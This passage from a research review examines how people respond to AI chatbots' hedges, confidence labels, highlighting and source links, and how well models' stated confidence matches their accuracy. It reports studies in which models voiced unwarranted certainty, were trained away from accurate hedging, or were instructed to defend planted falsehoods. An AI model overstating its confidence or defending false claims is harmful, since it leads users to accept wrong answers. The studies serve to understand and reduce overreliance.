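On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who answered without the AI. The group without AI also had the highest overall accuracy, but that is weak evidence about real search tools because this AI was right only half the time. The results do show that it is hard to undo a wrong answer's influence by hedging it.

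These results don't show that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, and a comparison of individual answers suggests that the impersonal wording reduced agreement more. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant drop. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

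The two results are compatible if first-person hedges made people more careful about every answer, including those without a hedge. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but some of their other findings fit it. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. In the first-person group, 20.7% of people attributed the hedges to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. People who doubt the system itself have a reason to check all its answers, not just the hedged ones. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones).

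Hedges seem to have led people to check answers somewhat more often. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. They did not click significantly more often on the links in the answer itself.

Because the researchers hedged answers at random, a hedge in this experiment carried no information about whether the answer was right. Real hedges should do better, and the results allow a rough estimate of how much better they need to be. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong (from 32.8% to 48.0%) and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right (from 94.8% to 83.1%). If a share p of the hedged answers is right, then:

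change in accuracy = 15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p

Hedging makes users more accurate only if the hedged answers are right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, which had smaller effects on individual answers, the threshold is roughly 70%. Hedging answers that are nearly always right will therefore make users less accurate. These thresholds come from eight questions, and people who had learned that a model's hedges were reliable might respond to them more strongly. But some threshold must exist for any hedge that also makes people less likely to accept right answers.

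### How people read confidence

An answer without a hedge comes across as confident, even if it doesn't express certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". People had to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

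The response to hedges is probably exaggerated here, because participants saw only the opening words. In the medical experiment, people read whole answers with sources and still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when people can find out over time whether the AI's wording is reliable. Three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds, seeing full answers and learning after each round whether they had chosen correctly. In one group, the AI always expressed certainty when it was right and hedged when it was wrong, and people chose correctly in 97% of rounds. In another, it expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. People chose correctly in only 86% of the remaining 30 rounds, even though the wording was now reliable. In the third, the AI needlessly hedged five right answers in the early rounds, but people recovered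 fully and chose correctly in 98% of later rounds. False confidence may do more lasting damage than needless hedging, although the groups were small and the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

Most real answers also contain an explanation, which can affect people's confidence as much as a hedge does. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and the questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

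People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while confidence scores taken from inside the models, which participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal calculations therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it was missing from the explanations.

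In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence followed the wording closely, but it also rose with length. It was highest for long explanations (typically between 64 and 115 words), lower for short ones and lowest for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements). The length of an answer can therefore offset some of the caution that a hedge at the start produces.

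Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where it happened to match, such as when a participant saw "not sure" on an answer in which the model had low confidence. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative.

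Better judgement about the AI also doesn't guarantee better decisions, because a hedge can prompt someone to reject an answer without giving them a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

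Context changes how people read the same words. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 50 people each, using a similar trivia game and again showing only the opening words. People relied on moderately confident openings such as "I'm pretty sure it's" five percentage points less often when the AI was otherwise very confident than when it was otherwise hesitant, since "pretty sure" sounds doubtful next to "I'm certain". They also relied on hedged openings more often for college mathematics (14.6% of the time) than for law (7.3%), perhaps because they expect computers to be good at calculation. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" made the AI seem much warmer but increased reliance by only 1.7% on average.

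How confident an answer sounds also varies with the reader's language. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), native speakers of seven languages read answers with various hedges and gave lower and upper limits for how confident the AI seemed. The limits were on average 23 percentage points apart in English and 29 in Hindi, so even one reader takes a hedge to cover a wide range of confidence. Japanese speakers saw less confidence in strongly worded answers than speakers of the other languages did.

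Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that models follow some of these conventions. GPT-4o produced mostly weak expressions in Japanese (59%) and mostly strong ones in Mandarin (80%). The extra hedges may not protect Japanese users, because a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt where hedging is ordinary politeness. When bilingual people played the trivia game in both languages, they were more likely to disregard hedges in Japanese than in English.

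### What calibration measures

If people respond to hedges, the next thing to establish is whether the hedges are accurate. Researchers call a model well calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches one of three confidence levels to each:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
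| 90% | 50 | 80% | 10 points too confident |
| 70% | 30 | 70% | None |
| 40% | 20 | 60% | 20 points too doubtful |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignore its sign, and weight it by the bin's share of all answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

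For the table, this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09, an average difference of nine percentage points. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so the result doesn't show whether a model is too confident, too doubtful or, as here, both.

Confidence scores can also have a low calibration error and still be useless. The model in the table gets 73 answers right in total. If it attached "73% sure" to every answer, its calibration error would fall to zero, but nobody could tell which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* with a model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to discrimination, which the AUC measures. The three-level model in the table has an AUC of about 0.60 (counting ties as half),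 so despite its calibration errors it is more useful than the perfectly calibrated one, whose AUC is 0.5.

Hedges require an extra step, because someone has to decide what percentage "probably" stands for. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings for a large set of hedging expressions and built a tool that converts new ones into confidence scores. Terranova and colleagues did something similar for seven languages, but converted each hedge into a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

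### Comparing a model's words with its internal confidence

Researchers can also ask whether a hedge reflects anything inside the model. They estimate a model's internal confidence in two main ways.

The first uses token probabilities, which a language model calculates for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. The largest is the model's confidence in its answer. For short written answers, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

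The other method, repeated sampling, is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten name the same city, the model's confidence in that city is 70%. This takes more computing, but it works even for commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

Terranova and colleagues compared these measures in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Aya, Llama, Gemma and EuroLLM families. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling and then hedges. Percentages that the models wrote themselves were the worst. The models favoured multiples of five and sometimes gave a confidence below 25% for their chosen answer, even though a blind guess among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

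When a smaller set of models answered questions without options to choose from, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities, but neither did well, with calibration errors of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively. In free text, the probability of a sentence depends on how natural its wording is and whether it is true.

A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence. For Yona and colleagues, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. Faithfulness doesn't require the answer to be right, so faithful hedges can warn users only about errors on which the model's answers vary. If a model named the same wrong city ten times out of ten, it would be faithful to name it without a hedge, and users would get no warning.

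For *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2. The models almost never mentioned their confidence when answering ordinary questions. When the researchers prompted them to express it, answers worded with certainty were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. The hedges therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but the confident wording was badly misleading.

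Rathi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on similar questions, mostly in September 2024, and it did better. When it used strong expressions of certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 18% in Mandarin and 15% on average across five languages. Much of this improvement came from higher overall accuracy rather than from a better match between wording and accuracy. GPT-4o got about 81% of all the English questions right, compared with about 89% of those it answered with strong certainty.

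Later tests compared models' wording directly with their internal confidence. Many of them use a scale from 0 to 1, which *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains. A score of 1 means wording and confidence match exactly, and 0.5 means they are unrelated, as when a model hedges at random or never hedges. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested a wide range of models and found consistently poor scores. Prompts that asked models to pay attention to their own uncertainty improved the scores by up to 61%.

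These models may have been using hedges consistently but differently from people. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, an attentive user could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several versions of Qwen3 and Llama. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, estimated the confidence behind each sentence by repeated sampling, and averaged that confidence for each hedging expression across 11 sets of questions.

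The translation was unreliable. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind each expression on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within 11 percentage points on similar questions, but only to within 26 points on a different set. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but partly because its expressions differed little in the confidence behind them. The standard deviation across expressions was only 0.08 times the mean. If that mean were 80%, most expressions would lie within about six points of it, and a user would learn very little from seeing one instead of another.

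Models did tend to rank their expressions in a similar order from one set of questions to the next. But Liu and Cohan found that this was largely due to the difference between hedging and not hedging. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Users of these models can therefore learn something from whether an answer is hedged, but little from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

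Companies have released newer models since these tests, and they may do better. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, express their confidence better than other models. In Liu and Cohan's results, however, larger models used hedges more consistently without making clearer distinctions between them.

### Why models hedge too little

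Part of the explanation is how companies train language models to be chatbots. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people pick hedged answers less often, the chatbot learns to avoid hedges even where they would be accurate.

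*Relying on the Unreliable* offers evidence for each stage of this process. In public collections of such comparisons, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers. People favoured plain text, with neither. A reward model trained on these collections gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Earlier versions of GPT-3 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, but the version trained on human preferences did the opposite.

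The raters' preference against hedged answers is small, and they may have rejected some of these answers for their content rather than their hedging, since hedged answers are more often wrong. The reward model's penalty is harder to explain this way, because the researchers had it score openings such as "I think it's" with no answer attached.

Terranova and colleagues compared each model's original version with the one trained to follow instructions. The trained versions had worse-calibrated token probabilities and less reliable agreement between repeated answers, but they made smaller errors when asked to express their confidence in words or percentages. This training can therefore damage a model's internal signal while making it better at reporting its confidence on request, though chatbot users rarely ask it to.

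Researchers are trying to train for honest hedging directly. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, have a model answer a question several times and put a confidence score on every sentence. Training rewards scores that match how consistent the answers are with one another. The model also predicts how well its scores will match, and among the answers with above-average scores for faithfulness, training gives more weight to those for which this prediction was accurate:

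weight = 2 − (predicted match − actual match)²

Another language model then rewrites the text, replacing the numbers with suitable hedges. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, without a loss of accuracy. They write that the earlier approach, prompting models to attend to their uncertainty, does reduce accuracy, although *MetaFaith* had reported no such loss. Human judges preferred the new method's hedges to those of the strongest alternative in an average of 96% of comparisons, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Those judgements concern the writing, and it is not yet known whether the hedges help readers make better decisions.

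### The cost of hedging everything

A company could avoid overconfidence by having its model hedge every answer, but the hedges would have the same weakness as a constant footer and would also put people off. In the *REL-A.I.* experiments, 74% of participants were willing to work again with an AI that sounded confident, but only 39.8% with one that often sounded unsure.

Hedging only the doubtful answers is hard because even a model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. That is at the lower end of the range they found in earlier research on factual questions, about 0.70 to 0.85. To cut its rate of wrong answers to 5% by declining to answer when in doubt, the simulated model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

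They propose giving such answers with a hedge instead of withholding them. Users would still see the right ones, but more than half of all right answers would carry a hedge. Out of 100 answers, the model would hedge 39 right ones and at least 20 wrong ones, so up to two-thirds of the hedged answers would be right. That is above the 57% threshold for impersonal hedges estimated from the medical experiment and just below the 70% threshold for first-person ones. When a model separates right answers from wrong ones only this well, even hedges that accurately reflected its uncertainty might do little for users' accuracy, unless they led users to check the answer rather than simply reject it.

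Yona and colleagues also address the commercial objection that users prefer decisive answers and that frequent hedging can look like incompetence. The complaints that led OpenAI to promise fewer caveats suggest the same. The researchers reply that in a long answer, the model can express doubt about just a single date or line of code, so the reader knows what to look up and can use the rest.

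## Do confidence labels, highlighting and source links lead people to check?

Expressing doubt about a single date or line of code helps only if the reader then checks it. Designers try to encourage checking with source links and with confidence indicators separate from the answer's wording, such as percentages or coloured highlights. Highlighting has the best result so far. In one product-search experiment, colouring doubtful figures roughly doubled the share of people who chose correctly on a question the model got wrong. Links can also reduce overreliance, but many people take them as proof without opening them. Confidence labels make an answer seem slightly more or less accurate, but it is unclear whether they lead anyone to check.

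### How often people check

Most chatbot users say they check answers at least occasionally. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults in the United States who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 39 said they never verified its answers, 14 said they always did, and the remaining 94.7% said they did some of the time, which includes people who check only rarely. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other internet users had said. Few people asked the chatbot how confident it was. About 81% had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days.

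Behaviour looks more divided when researchers record it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. The chatbot's answers included links, each page had a button that opened a web search for the question, and a browser extension logged the pages people visited. Eighty-two people consulted at least one page that was not an AI tool for every question, 63 never did, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others.

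Participants were no more likely to look at such pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They looked more often if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and less often if they trusted chatbots in general. Because they knew about the tracking and saw a search button on every page, they may have checked more than they would at home.

Visiting more ordinary web pages was not associated with more correct answers either, although consulting other AI tools was. This does not show that web search is unhelpful in general, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results.

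Records of real conversations also suggest that users question answers much more in some conversations than in others. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections. In 368,644 of these pairs, the answer made a claim or recommendation that the user could check. A language model sorted the users' replies to these answers into accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") and challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had users checking or challenging about 71% or more of the answers.

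The 28.7% is not a rate of verification, because the records don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere.

The wording of an answer was only weakly related to how people replied. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers with uncertain wording, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. The conversation's subject, the type of request and how far along the conversation was predicted replies somewhat better than the features of the answer did, but neither set of factors predicted them well.

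The answers often appealed to authority without giving readers a link to check. About 32% mentioned research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. The gap on users' screens was probably smaller, because a small manual check suggested that a third of the detected appeals to authority were false positives, and the collections seem to have lost many links. Only 0.5% of the collected answers from Perplexity, a search engine that normally shows its sources, contained an address.

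### Habits that go with overreliance

People in these records typically check an answer by asking the chatbot another question, which is a weak test. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a mistake in the other three, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

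It could do even less in the experiment with planted falsehoods described earlier, because the researchers had instructed the model to defend its false claims. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* reports five patterns in participants' clicks, scrolls and keystrokes associated with accepting or catching those falsehoods.

| Task | More overreliance | Less overreliance |
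|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Summarising an article or planning a trip | – | Scrolling through the task before turning to the chatbot |
| Ranking survival items | Returning to the chatbot's list for each item | Reading the chatbot's answer, then ranking the items alone |
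| Summarising an article | Skimming the page and pasting long passages | Going to particular places to type and delete |
| Ranking survival items | Hesitating, rewriting a question to the chatbot, then accepting its answer | – |

One participant who relied little on the model asked it what conditions on the moon were like and how each item might help, then used that information to rank the items. Others asked for a finished ranking and copied it without first working out what a good answer would need to contain.

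These patterns are correlations, and some come from very few people. For example, only seven participants kept returning to the chatbot's list. People who read the task first may be more careful in general, in which case making everyone else scroll through the instructions would achieve little.

### What people think "confidence" means

A label such as "85% confident" can help users decide which answers to check only if they know what the number refers to. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and found that they disagreed about its meaning. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during one interview.

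One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the system had already "double-checked" the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Another said a confidence indicator would help them decide how much research to do, which is closer to how designers want people to use it.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague unless the product explains how it arrived at the figure. Models' verbal hedges are vague in the same way, but a number can make the vagueness harder to notice.

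Warren and colleagues then tested such indicators on 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person looked at one screenshot of a conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about how to care for a snake plant, how to calculate an acceleration, or what dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, to use. The answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

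Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), they rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, both well above the midpoint.

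Among people who saw some expression of confidence, those who saw high confidence rated the answer 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those who saw low confidence rated it 3.62. The stated confidence carried no information about whether the answer was right, yet it affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so we can roughly estimate the effect of accurate labels by adding the confidence gap to the correctness gap. If every right answer had a high label and every wrong answer a low one, their ratings would differ by about 0.3 points, which would be an improvement but still a small difference.

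The choice of indicator mattered even less. No two designs differed significantly in how accurate people thought the answer was after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But people trusted answers with a simple confidence label or source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer had been right. After that, trust no longer differed between the designs, and people trusted right answers far more than wrong ones. This is only weak evidence against confidence labels, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong doesn't need a clue about it, and chatbot users are rarely told. The small effects before people knew whether the answer was right are a more serious problem for the labels.

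A confident label on a wrong answer could also damage trust later. When people learned the truth, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if they had seen high confidence, compared with 0.41 if they had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer cautious labels. That would reduce some of these drops in trust, but a label that is nearly always cautious has the same weakness as a constant footer.

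The main limitation is that participants rated a screenshot. They couldn't open a source, ask another question or look up the dose, and they had no decision to make. Labels slightly changed their first impressions, but the experiment couldn't measure whether labels lead people to check more.

### Highlighting the figure that needs checking

A highlight is more specific than a label because it can mark one doubtful number in an otherwise sound answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, after a first experiment had shown how readily people accept a wrong number.

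In that first experiment, 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a traditional search engine and others used a tool built on the model GPT-3.5. The last question included a car for which the model tended to give the wrong cargo space, apparently because it mixed up the figures for raised and folded seats. On this question, 93% of people using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the GPT-3.5 tool.

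Of the 51 people who used the model, 27 received a wrong answer on that question, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them rephrased the query or looked up one of the measurements separately. People using the model spent about half as long per question as people using the search engine (1.6 minutes versus 3.4) and rated their results as no less reliable.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool built on GPT-3. One group saw measurements with a token probability of 50% or less in red and all others in green. A second group saw only the red highlights, and a third saw plain text.

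| Display | Correct on the question with doubtful figures |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

Accuracy on the two easy questions was high in all three groups, so the colours did no obvious harm when the figures were right. People also rated the tool's reliability similarly with and without the colours.

The highlights worked because they led people to check. The clearest comparison is among people whose first query asked the tool to compare the two cars directly. With highlighting, five of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question when the figures were sound, and 15 of 31 did so when they were doubtful. Without highlighting, two of 19 did. This is rare evidence of a signal that led people to check wrong answers more than right ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people checked both equally often.

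However, the researchers had made checking unusually likely to succeed. They gave the model the correct measurements in advance for every query except the first one on the hard question, so anyone who saw a red highlight and asked again could get the right figures from the same tool. A real model might repeat its mistake and might highlight it in green the second time. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

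The usefulness of highlighting also depends on what it marks. Readers can look up a highlighted cargo measurement but not an improbable word in a logical argument, which may be why people in Bo and colleagues' experiment followed less of both the right and the wrong advice when such words were highlighted. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an earlier study of programmers by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code to which the model assigned a low probability. To be useful, a highlight has to predict what will need correcting, and the model's probabilities are only one way to do that.

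### Explanations persuade, and sources can correct

Most chatbots give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons could help people find mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. Kim and colleagues tested both possibilities, and the effect of source links, in an experiment with 308 people.

Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, with an explanation, three sources, both or neither. Each participant saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could click on the sources but were asked not to search elsewhere.

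Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Few of the other features described so far did both. Explanations and sources each also made people more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

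Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, and people agreed with wrong answers less often when they saw one of these than when they saw a consistent explanation or none at all. In the earlier sessions with 16 people, ChatGPT told one participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted them twice. A reader can notice such a contradiction just by reading carefully, but a consistent explanation of a false answer contains no such clue.

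Agreement with Theta is an imperfect measure of its influence because participants did not first answer on their own. The researchers had also chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Guessing would get half right, so many participants probably already leaned toward the wrong answer that Theta gave. This inflates agreement with wrong answers in all versions, but it doesn't explain why that agreement was lower with sources.

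The sessions with ChatGPT show that opening a source can help people catch a wrong answer. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. A participant at first accepted the result, then opened a source, noticed the mistake and answered correctly. In 11 cases people answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those they had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

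### When a citation stands in for a check

Researchers disagree about whether citations are a safeguard. Some argue that citations make checking easier, because a reader can open the cited page instead of searching for it, while others object that a citation looks like evidence even to someone who never opens it.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, found the second pattern among 20 people recruited at a London university. Participants used Microsoft's Copilot, built into the Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. For factual information, they trusted citations regardless of which website they linked to. Seeing a citation was usually enough for them, especially if the answer sounded plausible. One participant said she wouldn't spend more time once she had the information she needed.

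Another participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. When the interviewer prompted her to consider one of the cited websites, she assumed it was reliable because of its address and its connection to Britain's National Health Service. The page turned out to be about "Sage and Thyme", a course that teaches people how to talk to someone in distress. She still thought Copilot's list of drawbacks was correct because it seemed logical, although the irrelevant link made her wonder.

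Seymour and colleagues argue that citations can never fully solve the problem of wrong answers, because a model can make the same kind of mistake in a citation as in the text. They are right that citations can be unreliable, but citations are still useful because a bad link is often easier to recognise than a bad claim. The participant needed no knowledge of herbs to see that a page about distressed people did not support a statement about thyme, although she did have to open the page first.

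The two studies are compatible because they differed in what people could do and in how good the sources were. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, and asked participants not to search elsewhere, so the links were the only way to check. In the London study, Copilot's users could search freely and sometimes received irrelevant links. That study was also small, its participants were 25 on average, and it did not measure whether their decisions were right. They may have trusted citations more than most people do, since references in academic work are usually genuine.

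Whether links reduce overreliance overall depends on how many people open them. Suppose that opening a link makes someone less likely to follow a wrong answer by d percentage points, while an unopened link makes someone more likely to follow it by u points. If a share c of people open the link, then:

reduction in overreliance = c × d − (1 − c) × u

Source links help overall only if c, the share of readers who open them, is greater than u / (d + u). Here d is how much opening a link lowers a reader's chance of following a wrong answer, and u is how much an unopened link raises it. In an invented example where d is 50 percentage points and u is 10, more than one reader in six would have to open the links for them to help overall. If fewer did, the links would still help the readers who opened them, but more people would follow wrong answers overall.

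The share of people who open source links may well be low. In the medical experiment on hedges, people rarely clicked on the sources in the answers. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot always gave working links, but these made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. People who wanted to check nearly always looked for pages themselves. That may be the better habit, since a page chosen by the chatbot is likely to agree with it, but it means people seldom used the links as their designers intended.

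Expertise may not protect people from being swayed by a citation, since the physicians described earlier resisted wrong advice far less often when a citation supported it. A 2023 evaluation of popular AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that answers frequently contained inaccurate sources and statements that the sources did not support. Those products have changed since, but anyone who treats a link as proof relies on the link being accurate.

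### Making a check cheaper

When an answer makes ten claims and lists three links at the bottom, a reader who doubts one date may have to open all three pages and search each for the right passage. Designers can reduce that work by putting a link beside each claim, so the reader knows which page to open. If they also quote the passage there, the reader may not have to open a page at all.

Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees several designs of this kind. They wanted sources attached to particular claims and liked seeing the relevant excerpt, because it showed exactly what the chatbot had taken from the page. They also tended to prefer a section that expands within the answer over a pop-up window. One interviewee said she would probably not open a source if she was in a rush.

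These are preferences, and the evidence about behaviour is thinner.

| Design | What it saves the reader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Links after the answer | Searching for relevant pages | Less agreement with wrong answers when the links were good and participants could not search elsewhere (Kim and colleagues) |
| Links beside single claims | Working out which page supports which claim | Interviewees wanted them (Warren and colleagues), but Copilot's users often left its citations unopened (Seymour and colleagues) |
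| Quoted passage beside the claim | Opening the page and finding the passage | Preferred in interviews (Warren and colleagues) |
| Evidence that unfolds within the page | Leaving the answer | Preferred in interviews, and more engagement with sources in a fact-checking experiment (Warren and colleagues) |
| Button that opens a web search | Typing a new query | Present on every page, but 63 of 199 people visited no non-AI page (Yazan and colleagues) |

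Warren also led the fact-checking experiment, in which people judged whether claims were true or false. People who engage more with sources are trying harder to verify, but they may still miss the error. Someone checking a claim for a study also has more reason to open the evidence than someone planning dinner.

Quoted passages seem the most promising of these designs, because they put the evidence where people are already reading. They would have exposed the thyme citation without a click. But a chatbot can invent quotations, so the product would have to copy the words directly from the source page. Even a genuine quotation shows only that the source makes the claim, so readers would still have to judge whether the source is right.

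Seymour and colleagues suggest a button that sends the user's question to a search engine, since their participants already used search engines when they wanted to check. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot had such a button, and many participants ignored it. The experiment had no comparison group without the button, so it can't show whether the button increased checking. A search may also return the same pages that the chatbot used, in which case the user sees the same evidence twice.

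Making answers easier to check should most help people who check only sometimes, but they made up only 54 of Yazan and colleagues' 199 participants. People who never check might need a prompt at the right moment. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* suggests that a product could recognise habits such as rapid pasting and prompt users only then, which would spare everyone else the interruption. The researchers did not test such a prompt, and a company would have to record users' clicks and keystrokes to offer it.

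## What changes when a chatbot is presented as a tool, an expert or a companion?

People who trust chatbots in general check their answers less often, so a company might influence how much users check by how it describes the chatbot, even before the first answer appears. These descriptions change what people think, but have a smaller and less consistent effect on what they do. In most of the experiments that measured both, a new role or tone changed opinions of the chatbot, or of the people it argued against, but barely changed how much users relied on it. Researchers have done little testing of expert titles, even though these seem the most likely to cause overreliance.

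### How a product conveys a role

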